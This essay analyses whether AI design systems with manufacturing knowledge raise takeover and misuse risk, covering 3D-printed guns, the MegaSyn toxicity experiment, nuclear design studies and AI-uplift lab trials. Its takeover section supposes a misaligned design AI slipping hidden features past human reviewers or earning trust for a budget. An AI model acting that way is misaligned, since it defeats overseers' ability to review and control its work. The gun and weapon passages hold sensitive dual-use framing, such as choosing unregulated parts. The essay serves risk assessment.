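Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, accept that waiting for experiments would slow an AI down. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they give the analogy of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel by horse. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast because the shopping still takes an hour.

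They think intelligence can shorten the remaining hour too. A clever enough system could find the answer in existing data, run many quick tests at once, or build a device that works whichever of the system's ten best guesses is right. Similarly, engineers take much more care than software developers to get a space probe right before launch, because they cannot easily fix it afterward.

These methods could greatly reduce the number of trials, but several still require someone to run a test or build equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of space probes only partly supports their argument, because engineers test the components at length on the ground. A design-only system would have even fewer options than the AI they describe, since it could not arrange the quick tests itself and would learn the results only if people chose to report them.

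Constantin takes an intermediate position in *Rethinking AI* (2024). She no longer doubted that the industry would eventually create machines as intelligent as people. But she still thought hardware engineering required experiments, because papers, manuals and diagrams do not contain enough information for an AI to invent things that work on the first try.

Later results count against the broadest reading of her claim. The three prototypes that Claude designed for Anthropic needed no circuit fixes, and Svensson's synthesizer module worked when first switched on. But these devices used chips that other people had already designed and tested, which is the case the nanobot essay allows for. Noyron also designed its rocket engines using physics and printing limits that engineers had programmed into it. The basic measurements already existed for every kind of machine in these examples.

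An experiment at the University of Nottingham shows how hard it can be to get such missing measurements. In 2008, the physicist Philip Moriarty's group set out to move carbon atoms on diamond with the tip of a microscope. Theorists had already simulated the process and proposed designs for the tool. After ten months, the group had only a few poor images of the surface. Whenever the tip lost its fine structure, they had to move it to a metal sample, restore it there and bring it back. The work went much better after they switched to silicon. The simulations of the time did not prepare the group for these difficulties, though a future AI might have predicted some of them.

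Forecasters still disagree about how quickly AI could do this kind of work. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* quotes Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. It calls the claim bold and urges people to think harder about what building such things would take. Cotra is also describing a civilisation of agents doing research, which is very different from a single system sending drawings to a pump company.

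### What manufacturing knowledge adds

Design-for-manufacture knowledge describes existing processes and standard parts, so it helps most with machines that people already know how to make, which are usually the ones they can judge best. There may be no established process for making a radically new machine, which people could hardly judge at all.

| Kind of design | Can engineers judge it from the drawings? | Physical trials needed | What manufacturing knowledge adds |
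|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar machine, such as a pump | Mostly | Few | A lot |
| A huge arrangement of familiar parts, such as a computer chip | Each part, but not easily the whole | Some, after much simulation | A lot |
| A radically new machine, such as a nanofactory | Hardly at all | Probably many | Little until someone develops the process |

The middle row deserves the most concern. A chip consists of well-understood transistors, but it has too many for any engineer to go through, and AI systems already help design chips. Following the manufacturer's rules makes such a design buildable but doesn't help reviewers understand it. They have to rely on software to check the whole design and on evidence about how it was produced.

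As a rough calculation, suppose there is a 1% chance that a system has some other aim and, if it does, a 1% chance that it identifies how a particular product could serve that aim. If the system lacks manufacturing knowledge, people build its design half the time, and the feature that serves the aim gets through four rounds of review 24% of the time. If the system has that knowledge, people build its design 90% of the time, and the feature gets through one round of review 40% of the time.

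| System | Calculation | Chance per million designs |
|---|---|---|
| General model, without manufacturing knowledge | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.24 | 12 |
| General model, with manufacturing knowledge | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.40 | 36 |
| Narrow model, with manufacturing knowledge | 0.01 × 0.0001 × 0.9 × 0.40 | 0.36 |

The last row assumes that a narrow system is a hundred times less likely to see how a product could serve its aim, because it knows so little about people. All the figures are invented, and different ones could make manufacturing knowledge look more or less important. But that knowledge can only multiply the probability set by the other premises. Here it triples the risk, while removing most of the system's understanding of the human world cuts the risk a hundredfold. If the system has no other aim, the risk is zero in every row.

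A system that produces thousands of designs would have many chances to include a feature that serves its aim, but its reviewers would also have many chances to catch one. Finding a single suspicious feature could lead them to stop using the system and re-examine everything it had designed. The figures also describe only the chance that such a feature gets built, and one feature would normally fall far short of giving the system control that humans cannot take back. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions the book leaves unsettled, and the book considers AI with far more access to the world than a design-only system has.

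Most of the takeover risk therefore comes from the system's aims and strategic awareness, and from people's willingness to build things they cannot judge. For familiar products, manufacturing knowledge probably makes a modest difference to the already very small chance of a takeover. It could matter more if a company gives the system a budget because its designs are good, since a misaligned system could earn that trust without putting anything suspicious in a drawing.

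## Whether it would help people who want to cause harm

People who want to cause harm do not need a design system to share their aims. They need a design that works and that they can make. The argument that design-for-manufacture knowledge adds to misuse risk runs as follows:

1. Someone wants to cause serious harm and can supply the money and the labour.
2. That person lacks expertise, which a design can supply.
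3. A design that suits simple processes and common parts takes less skill and equipment to make.
4. More people can therefore make the harmful thing, and some of them will.

The first two steps are familiar from writing about AI misuse, and the third extends them to manufacturing. None of them requires the system to have an aim, understand politics or deceive anyone, so a printed manual could play the same part. In the takeover argument, manufacturing knowledge could only multiply a very small chance that a pump served some hidden aim. A user who wants to cause harm gains directly from a higher build rate, because he asks for designs that serve his aim. He also reviews the drawing himself, and he won't reject it for being dangerous.

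Someone who wants to make a weapon also needs parts and materials, which can matter more than skill. Suppose 10,000 people have a design for one and want to make it. The figures below are invented and based on the assumption that people with more skill are no better at getting the parts.

| Design | Can get the parts | Have the skill and tools | Able to make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult to make, with regulated parts | 1% | 10% | 10 |
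| Easy to make, with regulated parts | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| Easy to make, with ordinary parts | 50% | 50% | 2,500 |
| Easy to make, with a material that only governments hold | 0% | 50% | 0 |

Simplifying the weapon multiplies the number of makers by five, and replacing the regulated parts with ordinary ones multiplies it by another 50. In the last row, simplification does not increase the number of makers.

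Designers choose the parts, so a drawing can sometimes replace knowledge of how to acquire them. If a designer knows which parts the law regulates and avoids them, whoever has the drawing needs neither that knowledge nor a licence. The knowledge would not matter to someone whose ideal workshop already had every part.

### A generator that anyone could build

*The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (Wentworth, 2020) describes how a dangerous design might spread by accident. A user asks a future language model, GPT-N, for a cheap, simple fusion generator that he can build in his garage to power his house. The design works, he shares the plans online, and the world gets clean power. But he never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb, though the model would have told him they could. Other people eventually work it out, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear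 weapon in a garage.

The scenario is frightening because the generator is cheap and can be built in a garage, and both of these are manufacturability properties. The user had a perfectly good reason to ask for them, but they also make the bomb cheap and possible to build in a garage. If the same generator had needed a shipyard, thousands of specialists and ten years of work, the physics would still have let its owners turn it into a bomb, but nearly all of those owners would have been governments and very large companies.

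A designer who knew about the danger might be able to prevent this, for example by making the generator depend on a sealed part that only a licensed factory makes. This would reverse the usual practice of choosing parts that are easy to obtain, and it would make the generator less convenient for the user. Someone would also have to notice the danger before the plans were public.

Wentworth is mainly concerned that nobody will ask the right safety questions, because people who use AI on problems too complicated for them will not know what to ask. They also cannot take back information once they have shared it. He compares such an AI to a table saw, which is ordinarily safe only if its user is careful. Designers can add a mechanism that stops the blade when it touches skin, and they have to get it right only once instead of relying on every user to be careful every time. He concludes that the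 more complex the problems an AI system can handle, the more it needs its own model of what people want.

That conclusion conflicts with proposals to keep design systems ignorant of human affairs. Such ignorance would make it hard for one of Drexler's specialists to plan a takeover, but also to notice that a generator could become a bomb or that a bracket belonged to a gun. Developers could use a separate system that knew about weapons but designed nothing to check the specialist's drawings. That system would probably be better at recognising known weapons than at spotting a hazard nobody had thought of.

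One commenter on Wentworth's post objected that no tool is completely safe, and suspected that accident rates had fallen over the last few centuries as people learned to handle dangerous technologies. Another called the story a case of misuse rather than misalignment, since the model did what its user asked. That seems right, so a system could follow its user's wishes and still make the world much more dangerous.

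The most damaging objection was that the scenario treats design as the only obstacle. The commenter noted that a truck driver had reconstructed the first uranium bomb from public sources, yet nobody was setting off home-made copies, because a maker would also have to obtain the material and hide the work. (Another reader replied that the driver had only built a model without a uranium core.) Real nuclear weapons therefore belong in the last row of the table. Wentworth's generator stays out of that row only because he assumes that a household could get everything needed to build it, and nobody knows whether physics allows such a generator.

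One commenter imagined that 99% of the people who could invent the generator would see the danger and keep quiet. The other 1% would write all the articles about it, so a model trained to imitate those articles would imitate people who had missed the danger. The argument applies less to current models, which developers also train to solve problems, but public design files may well have the same bias.

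### A gun for people who could not buy one

Some designers of home-made guns have chosen parts to suit makers whom the law restricts. In 2013 the American group Defense Distributed released the Liberator, the first gun made almost entirely on a 3D printer. People downloaded the files over 100,000 times in two days, according to *Printing Terror*, a 2024 study from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Commentators warned of hijackings and assassinations, but neither had happened by the time of the study. The Liberator fired only one shot before it needed reloading and tended to fall apart, according to *Gun control is dead and we killed it* in The Conversation.

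A much more capable gun, the FGC-9, followed in March 2020. Its designer, Jakob Duygu, lived in Germany and wanted people everywhere to be able to make firearms, whatever their governments allowed. He adapted an earlier printed gun that relied on factory-made or extensively machined parts, which were hard to get where they were restricted and hard to make without a workshop. *Printing Terror* reports that European countries regulate none of the components in his version. Duygu also wrote step-by-step instructions in metric units for readers outside America and estimated that a novice would need eight days.

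This is ordinary design for manufacture, except that the factory is a home in a country with strict gun laws. Duygu treated the law as another manufacturing limit, like the reach of a milling cutter. He did this without an AI system, so the case shows what a manufacturable design can do, whoever creates it.

*The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, 2024) covers 186 cases from police and media reports between 2014 and August 2023. In these cases, the type of gun varied with the law. In the United States, only the frame or receiver, the part that holds the others together, needs a serial number, so American makers tend to print that part and buy the rest. These guns appeared in 87 cases, most of them American. In Europe and Oceania, where laws are stricter, most printed guns were hybrids, which combine printed parts with unregulated ones. Hybrids appeared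 in 64 cases worldwide, 46 of which involved the FGC-9.

The number of cases per year stayed in single digits until 2020 and rose sharply from 2021. Schaufelbühl and colleagues think more reliable guns and better instructions explain part of the rise, but the police also published more reports. The Conversation reports that neo-Nazis in Finland have since made FGC-9s and criminals in England have sold them. It describes the most extensive use in Myanmar, where rebels ambush soldiers with them and capture better weapons.

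Extremists' interest has grown too. *Printing Terror* counted 35 cases involving right-wing extremists in 18 countries from January 2017 to June 2024, with the annual number rising from four in 2020 to 11 in 2023. *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism* found printed guns more common among far-right groups than among jihadists or others. *Mitigating the proliferation of 3D-printed small arms and light weapons* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), reports at least 52 incidents between January 2017 and August 2025, but it covers extremists in general, so its total is not directly comparable with the 35 cases in *Printing Terror*.

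These figures support the claim that an easier design leads more people to try, but they are much weaker evidence that more people come to harm. Of the 186 cases, 164 were seizures of guns, parts or equipment, and only eight involved someone firing a gun, in one case an FGC-9. Schaufelbühl and colleagues could not tell whether people rarely used printed guns or the authorities rarely reported their use. In 12 of the 35 extremist cases, the suspects had design files but had made nothing. One British man who did try failed to produce anything resembling a firearm. UNIDIR still considers printed weapons peripheral to the illicit arms trade.

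American police are finding more printed guns. WBHM's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* reports that 20 cities recovered 32 in 2020 and 325 in 2024, though these were a small share of all the guns recovered.

Some people who printed a gun would otherwise have found another weapon. Resistance groups copied the British Sten submachine gun in secret workshops during the Second World War. *Printing Terror* cites a report that roughly 80% of the guns used in crimes in the United Kingdom between 2011 and 2012, before the Liberator existed, were privately made. The study accepts that printing did not fundamentally change what armed groups could make, but argues that printing greatly reduced the cost and skill involved.

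Counting only the people who can make a design can also understate its effect, because one maker can supply many users. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found four offers of sale, all of which included an FGC-9, at prices from €900 to €2,500. In 2023, three men became the first people in the United Kingdom convicted of trying to supply printed guns to other criminals.

An AI system that could design another such gun would add little now. *Printing Terror* cites a count of more than 2,100 plans for printed guns and related items already online, and enthusiasts help novices for free. The system would help more with a harmful product whose parts people could already get but for which nobody had published a practical design.

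### Forty thousand molecules that nobody made

A 2021 experiment in drug discovery shows how quickly software can propose harmful designs, and how much work it leaves undone. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, had built a program called MegaSyn to propose new medicines. It normally gave a molecule a higher score for its predicted effect on a disease and a lower one for its predicted toxicity. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, the company's researchers changed the program to reward toxicity as well. In simplified form, the change was:

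activity − toxicity → activity + toxicity

*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reports that within six hours MegaSyn generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Fabio Urbina, one of the researchers, said the work was no different from what they had done before to find drugs. The program generated these molecules because the researchers had changed what it searched for, not because it had acquired hostile intentions.

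The researchers made none of the molecules. They wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line, and decided not to narrow down the list, even by computer. They withheld details of the method from their paper, and Ekins recalls that the journal's editor and reviewers removed more.

*Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* (Hendrix, 2022) reports the researchers' view that the molecules MegaSyn designed could in theory have been made by companies that synthesize chemicals to order, of which there are hundreds around the world, under little regulation. A customer would still have to find a willing company, pay it and pass any checks. MegaSyn could not do any of this itself, but a person using it might be able to.

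The experiment therefore supports the second step of the misuse argument and barely tests the third. The researchers had trained MegaSyn mainly on drug-like molecules that chemists can make, which may have steered it towards others they could make. But a molecule's structure does not show how to make it, just as a drawing of a pump housing does not show that a foundry can cast it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-discovery methods, concludes that the experiment showed how easily people could redirect a drug-design model, but not that the new molecules were toxic, because nobody tested them.

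Someone looking for a chemical weapon might not want a new molecule. In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) point out that methods for making traditional agents are known and partly published, so they are easier to use than new ones. They also recall earlier fears that people would avoid export controls by 3D-printing equipment for producing chemical or biological weapons. By 2022, 3D printing had not developed as feared.

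Outside experts differed over how much the experiment mattered. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that generating so many candidates so easily could speed up weapons development. The time saved depends on how long the other stages take. If finding a molecule takes one month of a five-year project, cutting that month to six hours saves less than 2% of the total.

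The researchers proposed waiting lists for access to such models, and an interface that could limit what users asked for and how many molecules they received. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology made weapons easier to develop. Her objection has less force against a system that also works out how to produce what it proposes, because production is the stage where she expected projects to fail. Developers therefore have more reason to restrict production knowledge than a longer list of candidate molecules.

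### Where export law draws its lines

United States export law has long controlled information about making certain products as well as the products themselves. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover civilian goods with possible military uses, along with most non-military firearms. Their definition of technology refers to three main stages in the life of a product:

| Stage | What it includes | Example for a pump |
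|---|---|---|
| Development | Work before series production, such as design, analysis and prototypes | Choosing the shape of the housing |
| Production | Product engineering, manufacture, assembly, inspection and testing | Adjusting the walls so that a foundry can cast them |
| Use | Operation, installation, maintenance and repair | Replacing a worn seal |

Design-for-manufacture knowledge falls partly in each of the first two stages, but whether the law controls it depends mainly on the product. Export officials have little interest in an ordinary garden pump, but the control list includes certain pumps for corrosive chemicals because a weapons plant could use them.

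Even for a listed pump, many controls apply only to "required" technology, meaning the part specifically responsible for the performance or features that put the pump on the list. A casting limit that applies to every pump housing would not normally qualify. Published information generally falls outside the regulations. General manufacturing knowledge therefore crosses borders fairly freely, and controls fall mainly on its application to particular products.

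The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military equipment, distinguish drawings from manufacturing know-how. Under one exemption, American companies answering a Defense Department request for bids may send "build-to-print" data to suppliers in NATO countries and a few other allies without a licence. Such data lets a supplier make the product from engineering drawings without further technical help, on the understanding that the supplier already has the ability to do so. The exemption excludes manufacturing know-how, meaning the detailed processes and techniques that turn a design into a finished product of the required standard.

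A good design system blurs this distinction. It produces only drawings, but it may already have settled questions that once required the supplier's know-how, such as how thick to make a wall or which joint will survive assembly. A drawing for an expert machinist and one for a hobbyist might look equally like build-to-print data, although far more people could use the second. The exemption avoids much of this problem because the exporter knows who will receive the drawings, unlike someone who posts a design online.

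The Commerce Department's export controls on published firearm designs depend on how easily someone can make the product. Published information normally falls outside the Export Administration Regulations. Under section 734.7(c), however, the regulations still cover software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, if someone posts it on the internet in an electronic format that is ready for a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment. The department adopted the rule in 2020, and a court case delayed it until 2021.

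Under this rule, the regulations can cover a machine-ready file of a gun but not a published book of drawings of the same gun. The two may describe identical shapes, but they differ in how much skill and work a person needs to make the gun from them. The third step of the misuse argument relies on this difference.

The rule fits hybrid guns less well, because a printer-ready file covers only some of the parts and a maker may rely on written instructions for the rest. American export law also has limited reach over a design that someone in Germany releases. The rule's wording suits public files better than private answers from an AI system. An answer sent to one customer is not published, so the general exclusion for published information might not apply to it. If the answer contained controlled technology, sending it to a customer abroad could count as an export.

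### Laws that apply to the printer

Other laws target the design files, the guns or the printers. Schaufelbühl and colleagues report that New South Wales, in Australia, has made it an offence to possess the digital plans. British prosecutors have used terrorism law against people who held such files for ideological reasons. About a third of American states had already banned or regulated home-made guns by 2026, when New York went further with a law aimed at the printers. Lieb (2026), in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, describes it as the first of its kind. It could force manufacturers to equip printers sold for homes and businesses with technology that blocks them from making guns.

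California adopted a similar law in the autumn. Its main requirement cannot take effect until the standards organisation ASTM acts, and existing printers are exempt (Udinmwen, 2026, *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*). The exemption matters because more than 3 million printers are already in use worldwide, according to an industry estimate cited by Lieb.

Blocking at the printer could work whether a person or an AI system designed the part, and whether or not the designer knew its purpose. But the software would have to infer that purpose from the part's shape, and it could misclassify ordinary machine parts as gun components. AgentsCAD's classifier had the simpler task of naming features such as slots and pockets, and it still mislabelled 15% of surfaces. Anyone able to change the design could also change the shape that the software was meant to detect.

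Gun parts are presumably a tiny share of what people print, so even accurate software would raise many false alarms. Suppose one print job in 100,000 is a gun part, and the software stops 95% of gun parts and 1% of everything else. It would stop more than 1,000 harmless jobs for every gun part it caught. A workshop that printed pump brackets all day would soon look for a way to switch it off. Even if the software stopped only one harmless job in 10,000, there would be about ten false alarms for each gun part.

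## How far good instructions carry people who lack the skill

A design that is easier to make adds to the danger only if lack of skill was stopping people from making the harder one. A manual or an AI system can supply facts, but a novice who has them all may still ruin the part. Sociologists have studied this problem in the making of lasers and nuclear weapons, and researchers have recently begun to measure it in trials with AI.

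### What written instructions leave out

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi popularized the idea of tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a friend's face among a thousand others but can't say how they do it.

The sociologist Harry Collins found the same problem in physics in the early 1970s, when British laboratories were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser developed in Canada. The physicists were capable and descriptions of the laser were in print, but Collins found nobody who had built a working one from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with someone whose laser already worked, and some people failed even with that help. Laser builders later realised that one connecting wire had to be short. People who copied the layout of a working laser kept the wire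 short without knowing that it mattered, but circuit diagrams do not show wire length, so people who started from one could easily make the wire too long.

Once people know about the wire, a designer can put its length on the drawing, but some skills are harder to pass on. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't, such as the length of the wire. Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory, and communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group that has learned to work together. Much design-for-manufacture knowledge is probably weak tacit knowledge that was collected from people in workshops and turned into rules. A rule about overhangs spares the next designer a failed print,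 but no rule can give a machinist's muscle memory to someone who has never used a lathe.

Jia and colleagues also rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. The last column of the table below adds roughly comparable tasks in making a water pump, but the learning times apply only to the laboratory skills.

| Laboratory skill | Time to learn | Comparable task for a pump |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without | Drilling a hole square to a surface |
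| Carrying out a whole procedure in order | Weeks to months | Fitting every part in the right sequence |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months | Tracing a leak to a badly seated seal |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years | Changing the casting method for a new alloy |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years | Finding out why a new pump shakes at one speed |

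Some argue that society should not count on inexperience for protection, because the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic skills. As evidence that many people can learn these skills, they cite the 7,500 students who compete each year at iGEM, a contest in engineering living things. But those students usually have teachers and a laboratory, so their success is better evidence of how fast people learn under supervision than of how a novice would manage alone.

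### A bomb design that stayed on paper

In May 1964 the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, began paying young physicists to design an atomic bomb. Three took part, all of whom had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. The laboratory gave them basic technical and computing support but limited them to unclassified sources. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country might next acquire the bomb. It ended in April 1967 after three person-years of work, and Livermore's weapons experts apparently judged the design credible.

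The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, reports the experiment's conclusion that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. One participant called it "truly a do-it-yourself project". But nobody built the bomb, and a 2003 release by the Archive describes a plan for a device that would have been as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb if built and tested.

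The experiment is good evidence that keeping designs secret would not stop a government that employed trained physicists. It is weaker evidence about amateurs, because the participants had doctorates in physics. It also did not test whether anyone could make the parts or obtain the nuclear material. If a weapons programme employed 1,000 people for five years, an AI system that produced the whole design instantly would save three of the 5,000 person-years, or 0.06% of the labour.

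For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers, who described judgement that newcomers acquired over years of working with experienced colleagues. Computer models did not capture everything that happens in an explosion, so designers had to judge how far to trust the results. Making the parts also took practised skill with difficult materials. MacKenzie and Spinardi noted that most later weapons programmes took longer than the Manhattan Project, although their members knew a bomb was possible and some had detailed information about the American one.

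"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) concludes that if people stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for long enough, the skill would die with those who had it, and anyone starting again would have to reinvent part of it. The slow pace of later programmes is ambiguous evidence for this. Missing skill could have delayed them, but so could other problems, since most had less money than the Manhattan Project and all had to produce nuclear material. There is no control group to separate these causes.

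### 153 novices and eight weeks

The largest randomised controlled trial of LLM assistance for novices in biology took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests how AI affects biology, ran the trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-in materials (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

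Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. The 76 people in the internet group had search engines, videos and online textbooks. The 77 in the AI group also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The staff gave both groups goals but no procedures or other technical instruction, and an inventory that included materials they did not need. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, and the scorers did not know who had used AI.

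The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Result | AI group | Internet group | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

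The trial's P value of 0.759 means that if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well compared with the internet group about 76% of the time. The trial therefore gives no sign that AI helped people complete the core workflow, but it doesn't rule out a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a cut of about three quarters to a 2.6-fold increase. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

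AI helped more with the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the success rate was higher in the AI group than in the group without AI. The exception was the last step of assembling DNA. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI would raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it suggests a modest benefit.

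More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher, although this requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy. That supports Jia and colleagues' view that people can learn basic laboratory skills quickly. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to hold and move things. People in the AI group became somewhat less confident in the models between weeks two and eight, while people without access to AI became more confident that it would have helped them.

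The result surprised most of the people who tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Skilled people may no longer notice how much they know, which would explain the virologists' larger error, although the differences between types of forecaster could easily be chance.

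For misuse, the few who succeed matter more than the average. Nine of the 153 participants (5.9%) completed the core tasks in eight weeks with no instructor, and most of those nine did not have AI. Lack of skill therefore stopped most novices, but not all. A real attempt would be much harder, because the participants were given a laboratory and materials, did simplified versions of some of the work and never had to combine the tasks into one project.

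### Wrong advice as well as unpractised hands

When a novice with an AI adviser fails, either the advice was bad or the novice could not carry it out. In Hong and colleagues' original coding, most failures at assembling DNA seemed to be failures of execution. Of 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 appeared to have asked for the right ones, yet only 12 completed the task.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reached a different conclusion by reading the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and the 12 successes were among them.

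| Stage in the AI group | People | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | |
| Used a plan that could work | 29 | 48% |
| Completed the task | 12 | 41% |

Choosing the right pieces of DNA requires no manual skill, since a computer can work it out from the sequences. If all 60 had begun with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench. But bad advice still seems to have prevented many successes in the AI group, and better models could avoid that even if people's manual skill didn't improve.

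According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they handle badly worded questions better. The forecasters were more cautious: after learning the 2025 result, their median prediction was that 7% of an AI group would finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis, which might have led some of them to expect more. No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published.

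A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory had more encouraging results for AI, but they could easily be due to chance. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten staff members with no experience of such work to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, and five could use only the internet. Three people in the AI group succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one in the other group. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without AI, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time.

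After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the other group, although its account of the second attempts implies two. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so neither group's results show what people could do entirely alone. During preparations for the trial, an earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. An adviser who does not know which machine is being used will make this kind of mistake in a workshop.

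When the work stays on a computer, AI helps novices much more. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments difficult problems from eight sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. People with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did even better working alone, so the novices were not using them as effectively as possible.

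These numbers are not directly comparable with Active Site's because the people and tasks were different. But both sets of results fit the explanation that 2025 models supplied a lot of knowledge and much less of the ability to use it at a bench. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, and conclude that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The Active Site trial is a reason to doubt that conclusion for a typical novice with eight weeks, but it did not test someone with a year and a strong motive.

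Skilled people may gain more from AI than novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds mixed evidence from laboratory tasks and suggests that experts could use AI to move into neighbouring fields. An expert can recognise a wrong answer and knows what to ask next. Anthropic has found that its models help biologists with doctorates write better plans, but this finding covers only the written plans, not laboratory work. In a 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, working scientists had so far noticed less benefit in laboratory work than elsewhere, according to Hall's report *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

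Trials also take much longer to run than new models take to appear. In an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the Active Site trial's senior researchers writes that the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and that companies released four new frontier models while it was running. Testing whether AI helps teams of experts would be even harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

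One recent pilot tested 2026 models with technically skilled people, but on a software task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Both groups had AI, so the pilot measures progress between models, not the total benefit of having one. It suggests that results from 2025 are already a poor guide to what AI can do on a computer, but it doesn't show whether AI help with bench work has improved as quickly.

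### What carries over to manufacturing

The participants in these laboratory trials received advice about a job whose difficulty was mostly fixed, but a design system can make the job easier. For example, if a novice keeps fitting a pump's seal crookedly, an adviser can explain how to hold it, while a designer can add a groove to the housing that the seal fits only one way.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose making a pump takes ten skilled operations and a novice gets each one right 80% of the time. If the operations are independent and one mistake ruins the pump, the chance of success is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Advice from an AI model that raised success at each operation to 85% would increase that chance to about 20%. A redesign that cut the skilled operations from ten to three would increase it to about 51%, and the two together would increase it to about 61%.

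| | No advice | AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Original design, ten skilled operations | 11% | 20% |
| Simplified design, three skilled operations | 51% | 61% |

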